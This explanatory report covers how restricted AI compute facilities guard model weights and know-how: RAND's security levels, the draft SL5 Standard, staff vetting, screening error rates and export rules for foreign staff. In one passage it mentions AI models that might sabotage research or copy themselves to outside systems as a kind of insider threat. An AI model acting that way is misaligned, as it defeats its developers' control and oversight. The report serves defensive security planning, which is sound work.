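# Security and personnel controls at restricted AI compute facilities

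## What these sites protect, and from whom

A restricted AI compute facility holds advanced AI models, or the computers that train and run them, and only approved people may enter or use it. These facilities include data centers with thousands of specialized chips and offices from which researchers reach those chips over a network. Private companies run most of them. They restrict access because the files and know-how inside cost a great deal to produce, and because competitors, criminals and foreign intelligence services want to get them without paying.

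Fences and encryption keep strangers out, but a site must still give some people access. An insider is anyone with legitimate access who could misuse it, including contractors and suppliers. The term covers honest staff as well as dishonest ones, because an employer rarely knows in advance who is dishonest.

### What a thief could take

Security planners worry most about model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Whoever copies them can run the model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US research organization RAND, explains that weights are an attractive target because a thief gets the results of training without paying for it. Reported training costs had by then reached $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. To use stolen weights, a thief needs only knowledge of the model's architecture, which might be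 inferred from the weights, and some computing power, which RAND estimated would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is about three-quarters of a word). The developer can no longer monitor or limit what anyone does with the stolen copy.

An AI model can be worth stealing even if it is not on sale. During a long training run, the software saves checkpoints so that a crash does not wipe out weeks of work. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) points out that each checkpoint is also a portable copy of the unfinished model. A company may also keep its best finished model for its own use. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft security standard for AI sites, takes as a primary case a company close to automating its own AI research. It argues that the model's value to such a company comes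 more and more from internal work and less from serving customers. An unreleased model like this could be the most valuable thing on the site.

These sites also protect know-how. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), a second RAND report, defines algorithmic insights as the novel techniques, methods and design knowledge that materially improve AI systems. Examples include a better training procedure or a cheaper way of running a finished model. Between 2012 and 2023, such improvements halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. Stolen weights give a rival one working model immediately, while a rival can apply a stolen insight to every model it builds afterwards, provided it has the chips, data and engineers to do so. A thief without those resources might still sell the insight to someone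 who has them.

### Why know-how is harder to confine than a file

The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, which makes them slow to steal. At one megabyte per second, a one-terabyte file takes more than eleven days to transfer out of a building. Thiergart and colleagues therefore propose a physical cap on the data rate out of the Weight Enclave, the isolated part of the network whose systems have direct access to protected models, so that the weights stay inside even if every other defense fails. Most people who work with a model don't need to read the file itself, and RAND recommends software interfaces that let them use the weights without being able to copy them.

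Neither measure does much to protect an idea. Some insights take up tens of thousands of lines of code, but others fit into a few sentences, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend. Their example is the attention mechanism in the transformer, the design behind current language models. Participants in their workshop thought such an idea could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. A single training recipe may exist as code on a laptop, in an internal document and in the memory of the people who devised it, and each of these can leak in a different way. Many people also need the recipe to do their jobs, whereas few need the weights.

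Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' central defense is compartmentalization, which means dividing up information so that few people know the whole. At the higher levels, they add limits on researchers' travel and communication. They concede that these measures burden daily work more than guarding a file does. These measures are much of the reason personnel controls in AI security proposals are so intrusive, and a company that cares only about protecting its weights could manage with less intrusive controls.

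### What a saboteur could damage

An attacker may prefer sabotaging a model to stealing it. The Foundation for American Innovation lists poisoned training data, manipulated checkpoints and attacks on the management plane, the systems operators use to administer the machines. A single compromise there can spread across a whole cluster. Recovery is expensive because the chips sit idle or repeat earlier work.

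Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a May 2025 talk, argued that sabotage becomes more tempting as rivals catch up. A state with an equally good model has little left to steal, but it can still gain by slowing its rival, perhaps through covert damage that only gradually degrades results. Her argument relies on the premise that AI will soon speed up AI research so much that losing a few weeks or months could decide the race, and she said that nobody knows how long a delay would have to be to do so. But concern about sabotage does not depend on that premise. When Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society to rank priorities, a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets ranked first in importance.

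A thief needs a way to carry something out, while a saboteur only needs to reach the right machine, so even staff who could never read the weights matter for personnel security.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, sorted attackers into five classes by resources and skill, and defined a security level (SL) for each. It also listed the minimum measures a system at each level would need. The last column below lists some of the measures that concern people.

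| Level | Attacker it should stop | Examples | Measures for staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Hobbyist hackers, untargeted mass attacks | Basic security training for new employees |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Individual hackers, or skilled groups on low-priority jobs | Regular mandatory training, drills to find noncompliant employees |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Criminal hacker groups, disgruntled employees, industrial spies | Insider threat program, fewer people with access to weights |
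| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | Intelligence agencies that can mount more than 100 such operations a year | Advanced insider threat program, occasional integrity tests of employees |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | The handful of operations to which those states give priority | Supervised access for everyone, personal protection for key individuals |

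RAND first includes insiders at SL3, although it calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at SL2. The SL3 category is meant to cover people such as a disgruntled employee acting for private reasons. But RAND's list of 38 attack methods also includes bribery, extortion and planting job candidates, and each class of attacker has all the capabilities of the classes below it. A site that aims for SL5 must therefore account for insiders backed by a state.

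The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but increasingly disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. They also disagreed about how many people should be authorized to access the weights. Some insisted on cutting the number to the low tens, and others called such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. RAND offered the levels as a guide for security teams, not as a compliance regime. In 2024, it judged that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

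Brass-Gershovich and colleagues have since drawn up a parallel scale for algorithmic insights, with the same five classes of attacker. A company may aim for different levels on the two scales, such as the fourth for its weights and the second for its insights.

### The SL5 Standard

The most detailed attempt to turn the top level into requirements comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that started work in March 2025. Its technical track includes about 100people, among them security engineers from AI companies, government specialists and data center providers. Lisa Thiergart, Yoav Tzfati and four co-authors published version 0.1 of the SL5 Standard in March 2026 as a preliminary, non-binding proposal. The SL5 Standard acknowledges senior security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI, but states that being named does not signal endorsement of the whole document.

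The Task Force wants AI companies to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. The first version therefore focuses on requirements with long lead times, such as buildings, hardware and vetting programs. The draft is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, the US government's general catalogue of security controls, and states only what SL5 would add or change. For planning purposes, it assumes an adversary equal to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion.

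Thiergart and colleagues divide the work into five streams:

- **Network:** the protected network has no connection to outside networks, and the Weight Enclaves are isolated again within it.
- **Physical:** buildings follow parts of ICD 705, the US intelligence community's rules for rooms that hold its most sensitive information.
- **Machine:** the chips themselves protect the model, even when an attacker controls the computer around them.
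- **Personnel:** five Sensitivity Levels tie the depth of vetting and monitoring to how close a job comes to the protected models.
- **Supply chain:** the company checks hardware, suppliers and incoming data for tampering.

The authors are least sure of the personnel stream. They call it the strongest feasible private approximation of government clearance programs, but leave open whether any private program is enough against the adversary they describe. They also count AI models that might sabotage research or copy themselves to outside systems as a distinct kind of insider, though this version contains no measures specific to such models.

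### Where AI companies stand

Companies do not publish where they fall on the scale. In her May 2025 talk, Thiergart gave a rare public estimate that most leading developers were just finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, a few of the most advanced were perhaps starting on parts of SL4, and some were much lower. She presented this as her own assessment from contact with the companies, and it is now well over a year old.

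Later sources are vaguer but suggest the same. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), security levels vary across the industry. Some developers have committed to protecting weights against cybercrime syndicates and insiders, which corresponds to SL3, while others have made no public security commitment. A commitment is weaker evidence than an audit. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who use their own scale, write that most leading developers "might already be implementing" the measures at its lower levels. Better estimates would need an agreed way to measure security, but the Foundation for American Innovation found in February 2026 that the most widely used security standards were not designed for AI training. Gekker and colleagues list protocols for auditing AI companies among the ten most important priorities, though three members of the group work for a firm that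 sells such audits.

### Who works at a site, and what they need

Researchers need ideas, results and computing time. Few of them need to handle the weights directly, because the draft SL5 Standard lets most experiments run outside the Weight Enclave. Fine-tuning a protected model or studying its internal workings must happen inside. A few employees, called weight custodians, manage the storage, the encryption keys and the approved routes to the model. They have the most dangerous access to the weights, but a researcher who has never handled the weights may know far more that would be useful to a competitor. Executives also know about plans and results.

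Technicians who replace failed parts and maintain power and cooling need physical access to the machines, but not to the data stored on them. Physical access is still a risk, because an attacker can use tools such as a $180 USB cable, mentioned by RAND, that gives full remote control of a device. The draft would put all hardware on the protected network inside hardened Red Zones, where only people at the highest Sensitivity Level could walk unescorted. Guards need access to doors, cameras and visitor logs but not an account on the research network, so the main risk is that they let an intruder in or ignore a breach.

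Suppliers have a kind of access through the equipment and software they deliver, even if they never visit. From SL3 upward, RAND recommends that companies monitor the whole supply chain, including air conditioners. Construction workers have usually left before the first model arrives, but a device they hid in a wall could still be there.

### Kinds of site

A city office has most of the people who understand the models, along with their conversations and screens. Thiergart and colleagues allow the protected network to extend to such an office, for example in San Francisco, if it meets the same requirements as the data center. The alternative would be to move researchers to the data center, but Thiergart said in 2025 that none of them want to go to the desert. A remote private data center has the weights, technicians, guards and contractors, but perhaps no researchers. At both kinds of site,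 the company's own powers come from property law and employment contracts, backed by ordinary police and courts.

A site's legal position depends on where it is and who runs it. A data center on federal or military land in the United States may lie in a federal enclave, where only the federal government can legislate and state law and local police may have little role. A site abroad falls under the law of its host country, whose government may itself be a threat. RAND warns that companies will find it significantly harder to protect weights in countries whose intelligence services have a history of using state power against targets on their own soil. Under a proposed national project, the government would direct the work itself and could gather models, machines and staff in one place under its own rules.

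### The public record on theft

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, and none seems to have come to light between then and November 2026. Thefts could still have gone undetected or undisclosed. Several national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the top-tier state attacks they knew of had never become public, and most intrusions by such groups go unnoticed for years. Apart from thefts, RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024.

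Rivals can also copy much of what a model does without obtaining its weights. In distillation, they send a model large numbers of questions and train their own system on the answers. US agencies warned in September 2026 that six China-based firms had done this on a large scale to models from several US companies, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Building access controls do not prevent distillation through a public product.

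The recorded insider cases concern know-how and designs. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. Help Net Security's *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets* (2026) reports that between May 2022 and April 2023 he took more than 2,000 confidential pages on Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into one system. It also reports that he uploaded the pages to his personal cloud account while he maintained ties with two companies in China. The Justice Department called his conviction the first on AI-related economic-espionage charges, according to Mint's *Theft of trade secrets is on the rise*.

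Other cases are still allegations. xAI is suing a former engineer over secrets about its Grok chatbot. A former OpenAI engineer is accused of hiding a recorder in an executive conference room (Law360, *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room*) and faces trial on 20 January (Constantin, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*). In February 2026 a grand jury indicted three engineers over processor secrets from Google and other firms. Prosecutors say that Google's systems detected one of them and that the company cut off her access in August 2023 (San Jose Inside, *Three Iranians Charged with Stealing Trade Secrets from Google*). They allege that the files were already on personal devices by then, and that she and her husband spent months photographing confidential material from computer screens.

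## How staff are vetted and cleared

Vetting means trying to judge whether a person is likely to misuse access, both before granting it and at intervals afterwards. The US government has a long-established vetting system for granting security clearances, which are decisions that a person may have access to classified information. A company that does no classified work usually cannot put its staff through that system, so the SL5 Standard includes a private version modeled on it.

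### Rating the job and finding a sponsor

To begin the government process, federal agencies must rate every national security position by the harm its holder could do. *Sensitivity level designations and investigative requirements*, in the online edition of federal regulations (the eCFR), sets three levels. Someone in a Noncritical-Sensitive position, such as a job that needs Secret information, could cause significant or serious damage to national security. Someone in a Critical-Sensitive position, such as a job that needs Top Secret information, could cause exceptionally grave damage. Someone in a Special-Sensitive position could cause inestimable damage. This level includes jobs that need Sensitive Compartmented Information, which agencies keep in separate compartments that people cannot access with a Top Secret clearance alone.

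A job can be Critical-Sensitive even if it involves nothing classified. The regulation lists positions with unlimited access to and control over unclassified information, including proprietary information, whose disclosure could cause exceptionally grave damage. That description fits a weight custodian well if a stolen AI model could do that much harm. But the regulation covers only positions inside federal agencies, so a private developer cannot use it. The terms of the contract determine the clearance level of a contractor's employee, according to the Department of Energy training course *Comprehensive Security Briefing*.

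*The Personnel Vetting Process*, a RAND guide for applicants by Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues, explains that people can apply for a clearance only if a federal agency or cleared contractor sponsors them and their duties require classified information. Before an eligible person can see that information, the sponsoring agency must also grant the clearance, and the person must have a confirmed need to know the specific information.

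A company without a classified contract usually fails at this step. Companies enter the system by signing a security agreement with the government. FISWG's *Standard Practice Procedures*, a sample handbook for contractors, opens with a statement that the company has made such an agreement with the Department of Defense to get access to classified information. An AI developer that does only commercial work has no reason to make one. Its model weights are private property and normally unclassified, so handling them doesn't require a clearance, even if they are worth more than many secrets. A developer with a defense contract can seek clearances for the people who work on it, but this may leave out most of the researchers who know how its best models work.

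### From questionnaire to decision

Once an applicant has a sponsor, they complete the Standard Form 86 (SF-86), a long background questionnaire. Some also give fingerprints, and the investigation cannot start until these arrive. The agency then checks the applicant's identity, citizenship and credit, and searches federal financial and law enforcement databases. If it finds nothing alarming, it may issue an interim clearance, which it can withdraw at any time. Some agencies do not issue interim clearances, because the applicant would gain access before the full investigation is over.

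The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) carries out more than 95 percent of background investigations. An investigator compares the applicant's answers with records and, for more sensitive jobs, interviews the applicant and people who know them. An adjudicator, not the investigator, then decides the case by reading the finished file and judging how much risk the person presents.

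Adjudicators across the government apply the *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), usually known as SEAD-4, which the Director of National Intelligence issued as Security Executive Agent. The guidelines pair warning signs with circumstances that can excuse them. The warning signs in the section on money include spending beyond one's means, failing to file tax returns, borrowing to gamble, and having wealth that known legal income cannot explain. Debt may make a person easier to bribe, while unexplained wealth may mean that someone has already paid them. An adjudicator can discount a problem if, for example, it happened long ago. Other guidelines cover foreign influence and foreign preference.

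Agencies can reach different decisions on the same facts because they have different missions and accept different risks. Some also require a polygraph or a medical or psychological exam. Unsuccessful applicants may have a right to appeal.

A favorable decision used to stand for five to ten years before the next investigation. The government now relies on continuous vetting, which means repeated, automated checks on people after they have been granted access. Walsh and colleagues list seven categories of data: terrorism, foreign travel, suspicious financial activity, criminal activity, credit, public records and agency-specific information. The number and type of checks depend on the job's risk. Cleared staff must also report certain changes in their lives and update their questionnaire every five years. These measures address risks that hiring checks can miss, since an honest recruit can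 fall into debt or meet a foreign intelligence officer years later.

### How long a clearance takes

Published waiting times vary widely because they cover different parts of the process and different applicants. *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026), from ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for cleared workers, covers applicants from industry. The site has since published longer times, apparently for spring 2026. The *TW 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026), from the Performance Accountability Council, which oversees federal vetting reform, leads with a much shorter figure that covers only the investigation. Jones's *DCSA Processing Times*, a blog post for employers of cleared staff, compares the council's government-wide figures.

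| What the figure covers | Secret | Top Secret | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry applicants, start to finish, October to December 2025 | 156 days | 227 days | ClearanceJobs |
| Industry applicants, start to finish, latest figures | 197 days | 243 days | ClearanceJobs |
| Whole government, start to finish, one quarter of 2025 | 92 days | 205 days | Jones |
| DCSA investigation only, by the end of March 2026 | 44 days | 57 days | Performance Accountability Council |

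For industry applicants, adjudicating a clearance now takes longer than investigating the applicant, so faster investigations would not remove the main delay. The latest figures for Top Secret clearances are 20 days to start the case, 97 to investigate and 126 to adjudicate.

These figures may understate how long clearances take. Several cover only the fastest 90 percent of cases, which leaves out the people who wait longest. Jones also noticed that the council first gave the government-wide Secret figure as 104 days and later printed 92 for the same quarter without mentioning the change. More seriously, GAO, the audit office of Congress, found that much of the data given to Congress and the public for 2020 to 2024 understated clearance times. Officials told the auditors that they had corrected the method for data from fiscal year 2025 onward.

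Under the SL5 Task Force's plan, a company should be able to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to, but a Top Secret clearance takes an industry applicant about eight months. A company that hoped to use government clearances would have to start vetting people before it knew whether it needed the clearances, or rely on interim access during the period of greatest concern.

### The private version in the SL5 Standard

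Thiergart and colleagues follow the government's sequence closely but give the company the agency's role. The table compares the government's procedure with their March 2026 draft, which is still a proposal.

| Step | US government | Draft SL5 Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Rate the job | Three levels, by possible damage to national security | Five Sensitivity Levels, by access to protected models and critical systems |
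| Start the process | An agency or cleared contractor must sponsor the applicant | The company decides |
| Collect information | SF-86 | "Private SF-86" at every level |
| Check records | Government databases, credit and public records | Sources that a private employer may lawfully use |
| Interview | Depends on the job | Applicant and references, at SenL-4 and SenL-5 |
| Decide | Government adjudicator, under SEAD-4 | Criteria in a separate framework document |
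| Check again | Continuous vetting, new questionnaire every five years | Rescreening every 18 months at SenL-1, rising to every 13 months at SenL-5 |

SenL-1 covers ordinary corporate access, and SenL-5 covers the custodians of the weights. The company assigns a level to every position and reviews it each year, or sooner if the duties change. Outside developers who work on its systems also get a level. People go through screening again if they move to a higher-level job or if their behavior sets off an alert. The company may let someone start work provisionally while vetting continues if it adds other safeguards.

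Under these rescreening intervals, a company would recheck an employee with ordinary office access nearly as often as a person who manages the keys to its best model. With 5,000 staff, even the 18-month interval would mean about 3,300 rescreenings a year, or 280 a month. The depth of the inquiry separates the top levels more than its frequency does, since an interview with a former colleague can turn up information that isn't in a credit report.

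Other proposals would require less vetting for most employees. *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026), an article on the national security law website Just Security, deals mainly with foreign staff and export rules but sets out a scale of checks that a company could apply to anyone. Most employees would need only a check of their legal status and a search of government lists. People who query unreleased models or run tests involving dangerous weapons would also face a review of their foreign contacts. Only the few who could move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards would face a detailed questionnaire, continuous vetting and a judgment based on SEAD-4. A company that followed this scale would collect far less private information than one that gave everybody a Private SF-86, but it would also know less about ordinary researchers, who may know valuable training methods.

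The SL5 Standard relies on a separate text, the SenL Framework Document of November 2025, which is meant to define the levels precisely and supply vetting procedures, decision criteria and safeguards for edge cases. The standard itself does not specify how a company should handle an applicant with large debts. A forum user posting as luiscosio, the name of one of the standard's co-authors, described the framework as a practical clearance system for AI assets. By this description, a company first labels its weights, training data and test sets by sensitivity, then ties each label to rules on who may have access.

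Self-certification is also a problem because a company might lose a product launch by rejecting a gifted researcher, a risk that a government adjudicator does not usually face. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether approval of a building by a company's own security chief gives meaningful assurance, and the same doubt applies to approval of staff.

### What changed in June 2026

The SL5 Task Force updated the working web edition of its standard on June 4, 2026, according to Thiergart and colleagues. The new screening text, *Personnel Screening*, offers two ways to vet people who can enter a Weight Enclave unescorted. Under a formal government partnership, federal investigators and adjudicators would vet them using existing authority, and federal rules would determine when to rescreen them. The Task Force expects this option to give the strongest assurance but warns that it may depend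 on new legal authority. A company could instead adopt the SenL framework on its own, though the framework would work much better with information from the government.

In the March version of the screening text, companies "may need to pursue" government help because private vetting has limits. In the June version, government help is one of two planned paths, and the one with the stronger assurance. The June version also drops the Private SF-86 and the interviews. The Task Force may have changed its mind about them or left such details to the framework document. The rescreening intervals remain, but only for companies that take the SenL path.

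The revision does not settle whether private vetting can be enough for SL5, and the SL5 Task Force's *Open Questions* still asks for evidence on this. The standard compensates in part by requiring two people to approve any sensitive operation on the weights, so that one bad hire is not enough to lose the weights.

### What a private employer cannot see or do

A company can ask an applicant about foreign income, but it often has no way to check the answer. *Stealth Stealing*, Lyons's (2026) written testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee, gives the example of a new employee who draws a second salary from a program linked to the Chinese military. No law requires foreign organizations to disclose such programs or the state's role in them. Lyons, a former CIA officer, co-founded the 2430 Group, which helps companies counter economic espionage, and his testimony argues for new laws. But private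 employers do have fewer ways to check applicants than government agencies, which can search federal databases for suspicious transactions and links to terrorism. Employers must largely rely on the applicant, public records and commercial data.

Some public evidence is easy to miss. Lyons says that Linwei Ding, the former Google engineer, openly pitched the stolen designs to investors in China as his company's advantage. A periodic search of foreign-language sources might have found traces of this, but a check at the time of hiring could not have, because he made the pitch later.

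A company that learns of a foreign payment to an employee may not know what to do. According to Lyons, talent programs and paid expert networks can operate legally in the United States, and no crime occurs until someone takes a trade secret. He wants the executive branch to designate organizations that engage in economic espionage, and Congress to make it a crime to knowingly accept money from them. Employers would then have firmer grounds to dismiss someone paid by a designated program.

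State law limits how a company may investigate job applicants. Most leading developers have their headquarters in California, where the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act (ICRAA) applies. According to Just Security, an employer that uses an outside firm to prepare an investigative report on an applicant must disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry in writing and get written authorization. The applicant may also request a copy of the report.

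Lyons argues that this in effect prevents counterintelligence checks, because an employer should not show a candidate what it suspects about them. A spy could learn from the report which part of their story had failed. The act still allows background checks, but it makes it hard to have an outside firm carry them out in secret. Most of what a firm would look for, such as false qualifications or unpaid debts, can be checked without secrecy. Companies that do their own research must still deal with what Just Security calls a patchwork of state rules on privacy, consumer reports and automated decisions. Thiergart and colleagues list California and Illinois law among the obstacles to monitoring staff that they have not resolved.

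Lyons and Just Security both want Congress to override part of the California law. Lyons would give technology companies federal authority to check employees for foreign ownership, control or influence. Just Security prefers a narrower exception for defined sensitive AI jobs, which would leave the protections in place for everyone else. The narrower exception fits the problem better, since few employees at an AI company have access that could justify a secret inquiry.

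### What Memorandum 11 offers

The federal government has offered, in vague terms, to help companies vet staff. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directed the Secretaries of War and Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the Director of the National Security Agency to develop, within 120 days, partnerships with "willing" companies to secure the most advanced AI technologies. These partnerships may include "assisting with personnel vetting".

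The word "may" makes help with vetting optional. Agencies have to develop partnerships, but they could satisfy the order by sharing threat intelligence or running joint security exercises without vetting anyone. The White House did not define the help, create a new kind of clearance or change the rules on sponsorship. The order also depends on available funds and gives companies no right they could enforce in court. *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*, a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes the effort as voluntary. The 120 days ended on October 3, 2026, but that does not show that any company has received help with vetting.

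Agencies could help in several ways without clearing a company's whole staff. Just Security suggests that the government keep the sensitive information and send the company only a recommendation about a person's access. This would ease the conflict with ICRAA, because the company would hold no secret report. But managers would have to act on warnings without knowing the reasons for them, and employees would have to answer accusations that nobody had explained. Full clearances would bring trained adjudicators and established rules but would add to an already long queue.

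Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a larger, national program with personnel security as one of its five areas. The White House also ordered a roadmap for computing resources that should include new AI facilities with high security requirements. If those facilities do classified work, their staff could go through the existing clearance system, but that would not help vet the people who build models at a private company.

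### Why most people a screen flags are honest

Spies are rare, which would make screening difficult even with more information. Suppose a company has 5,000 staff, including five spies, and its screen catches 80 percent of spies and wrongly flags 5 percent of honest staff. These rates are assumptions, and nobody can measure the real ones without knowing how many spies have passed the screen.

| | Spies | Honest staff | Total |
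|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 4 | 250 | 254 |
| Passed | 1 | 4,745 | 4,746 |
| Total | 5 | 4,995 | 5,000 |

The screen sounds accurate, yet only four of the 254 people it flags are spies, or about one in 63. The general formula, with *p* for the share of spies among the staff, *s* for the share of spies caught and *f* for the share of honest staff wrongly flagged, is:

share of flagged people who are spies = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

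If one employee in 1,000 is a spy, and a screen flags 80 percent of spies and 5 percent of honest employees, about 1.6 percent of the people it flags will be spies. This result depends mostly on the share of honest employees flagged, because there are 999 of them for every spy. For half of the flagged people to be spies, the screen would have to wrongly flag fewer than one honest employee in 1,000.

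A company could raise its threshold so that the screen flags fewer people. If the screen then wrongly flagged only 0.5 percent of honest staff but caught 40 percent of spies, it would flag about 27 people, two of them spies, and miss the other three spies. A higher threshold reduces false flags but lets more spies pass, and only a better screen reduces both errors.

The polygraph is the best-known case. In a 2003 review, the US National Research Council weighed the same trade-off for screening federal employees. A threshold strict enough to catch most spies also implicates many loyal employees, and loosening it to spare them lets most spies through. The council concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough to rely on for screening staff. Screening is also harder than questioning a suspect about a known crime, because the examiner does not know what, if anything, the person has done.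 The federal Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private employers from using lie detectors on applicants or staff, so AI companies mostly could not copy this practice.

Screening can still be useful, but an employer should not dismiss people on a flag alone. If the company dismissed all 254 people, it would lose 250 honest employees to remove four spies. It could instead check them again with a different method. If the second screen had the same error rates and made independent mistakes, it would flag about three spies and 12 honest people, so about one in five of the people flagged twice would be a spy. However, the two screens together would catch only 64 percent of spies, and real methods often make the same mistakes. For example, an applicant with relatives abroad may look suspicious both on a form and in an interview.

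These numbers also support the right to see one's report under ICRAA. When nearly everyone under suspicion is honest, many of them could clear things up if they knew what the report contained. Keeping reports secret protects the investigation of four people but denies 250 others the chance to respond.

Sensitivity Levels help mainly by reducing the number of people who need a deep inquiry. Among 100 weight custodians, the same screen would wrongly flag about five, few enough for a company to investigate thoroughly. A flagged person is also more likely to be a spy if spies seek out these jobs. If one of the 100 were a spy, each flagged person would have about a one-in-seven chance of being the spy.

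Frequent rescreening gives honest staff more chances to be wrongly flagged. At SenL-5, five rescreenings take nearly five and a half years. If each wrongly flagged 5 percent of honest staff independently, an honest custodian would have a 23 percent chance of at least one false alarm over that period. The true figure should be lower, because the same old debt would keep causing the alarm and a reviewer would already know about it if the company keeps good records of why it cleared someone.

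### What vetting can do besides catching spies

Defenders of vetting reply that catching spies is only part of its purpose. Their most convincing point is that vetting finds vulnerabilities, such as debt, addiction or a threatened relative, before a foreign service does. These are far more common than espionage, so a check with the same error rates as before would produce a larger share of correct warnings. If 250 of the 5,000 employees had serious debts, a financial check would correctly identify 200 of them and wrongly flag about 238 others, so nearly half of its warnings would be right. The company could then offer help or temporarily suspend a person's access to the weights, without having to decide whether they are disloyal.

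Deterrence is harder to assess. A spy who expects an investigator to call former employers may never apply, and a foreign service may have to spend years preparing someone whose history will hold up. The National Research Council accepted that even an inaccurate polygraph could deter some people and lead others to confess. But people deterred by vetting leave no record, so nobody can count them. Vetting also deters some honest people. Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues (2026), in *Insights and Tools to Improve the Applicant Experience*, found that confusing and slow federal vetting can discourage qualified applicants. Their study drew on earlier research, interviews and listening sessions, and does not estimate how many applicants are lost.

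Deterrence also depends on what a spy stands to gain. Lyons says that some Chinese talent programs offer signing bonuses of half a million dollars or more. He also says that the Justice Department brings only ten to twenty economic espionage cases a year, though he estimates that there are thousands of incidents. If his figures are right, a background check somewhat raises a spy's risk of being caught, but the reward is still much larger than the likely penalty.

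It may deter even less when a state threatens someone's family. Lyons describes Chinese nationals as often the first victims of this system, under pressure from the law, relatives and bans on leaving China. He proposes letting a researcher in that position report the coercion and be protected instead of prosecuted. A company could apply the same idea to its own vetting. Walsh and colleagues argue that applicants share more when they trust the process, and an employee who expects to lose their job for reporting a threat has a strong reason to keep quiet.

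## Employing foreign nationals in sensitive roles

If a foreign government can pressure its citizens abroad, a company could avoid the risk by keeping those citizens away from its most sensitive work. This would be difficult for US AI companies, which recruit much of their research staff from other countries, including China.

### How many researchers come from abroad

AI companies do not publish the nationalities of their staff, so the available figures come from counts of researchers. Just Security cites the first three figures below, which come from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and from MacroPolo, a think tank. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) cites the fourth, also from MacroPolo.

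| Group | Share | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Leading AI researchers based in the United States | About 70% born or educated abroad | July 2023 |
| Authors at NeurIPS and other leading AI conferences | 38% with a first degree from China, up from 29% five years earlier | 2024 |
| AI researchers educated in China | 72% working at US institutions | Cited in 2026 |
| Roughly the top fifth of AI researchers | Nearly 50% from China, judged by first degree | Cited in April 2025 |

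None of these figures measures citizenship. A researcher with an undergraduate degree from Beijing may now be a US citizen, and the 70 percent includes immigrants who have become citizens. The conference figures also include authors who work outside the United States. An export rule would therefore affect fewer people than the table suggests, but nobody has published how many people it would affect. *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* (Albergotti, 2026) says only that many Anthropic employees are foreign nationals.

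### The deemed-export rule

US law already limits what some foreign employees may see. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover civilian technology, including technology that also has military uses. If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States, the law treats the release as an export to that person's country, called a deemed export. A release can happen through a conversation, a document or a look at a machine. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the regulations. Its *Deemed Export FAQs*, written before 2013, justify the rule on the grounds that nothing transfers know-how more effectively than working side by side.

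A company needs an export license to share technology with a foreign employee only if it would need one to send the same technology to the employee's country. That country is the one where the employee most recently gained citizenship or permanent residence, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons (Deemed Exports/Reexports)* (2024).

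| Employee in the United States | Country that counts |
|---|---|
| Indian citizen on a work visa | India |
| Indian citizen with permanent residence in the UK | UK |
| Chinese citizen who later became a Canadian citizen | Canada |
| Chinese citizen with a US green card | None, the rule does not apply |
| Refugee or person with asylum | None, the rule does not apply |

Legal status is a poor indicator of a person's loyalty or exposure to outside pressure. The deemed export rule stops applying to a Chinese engineer the day they receive a green card, even though their family ties to China have not changed. BIS can examine a person's family, professional and financial ties, but it generally does so only when their legal status is uncertain.

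Under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), a company may employ anyone with the right to work, and needs a license only before it shows that person controlled technology. The difficulty for an AI company is knowing which technology is controlled. Design details of advanced chips can be controlled. A January 2025 rule would have added the weights of the most advanced models, but the Trump administration did not enforce it and formally rescinded it in November 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls in the Cloud* (2026).

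A model's answers are harder to classify. Just Security argues that current models can probably generate export-controlled technical information. An employee who tests whether an unreleased model can help design a chemical weapon might receive such information even if none of the files they opened were controlled.

### Technology control plans

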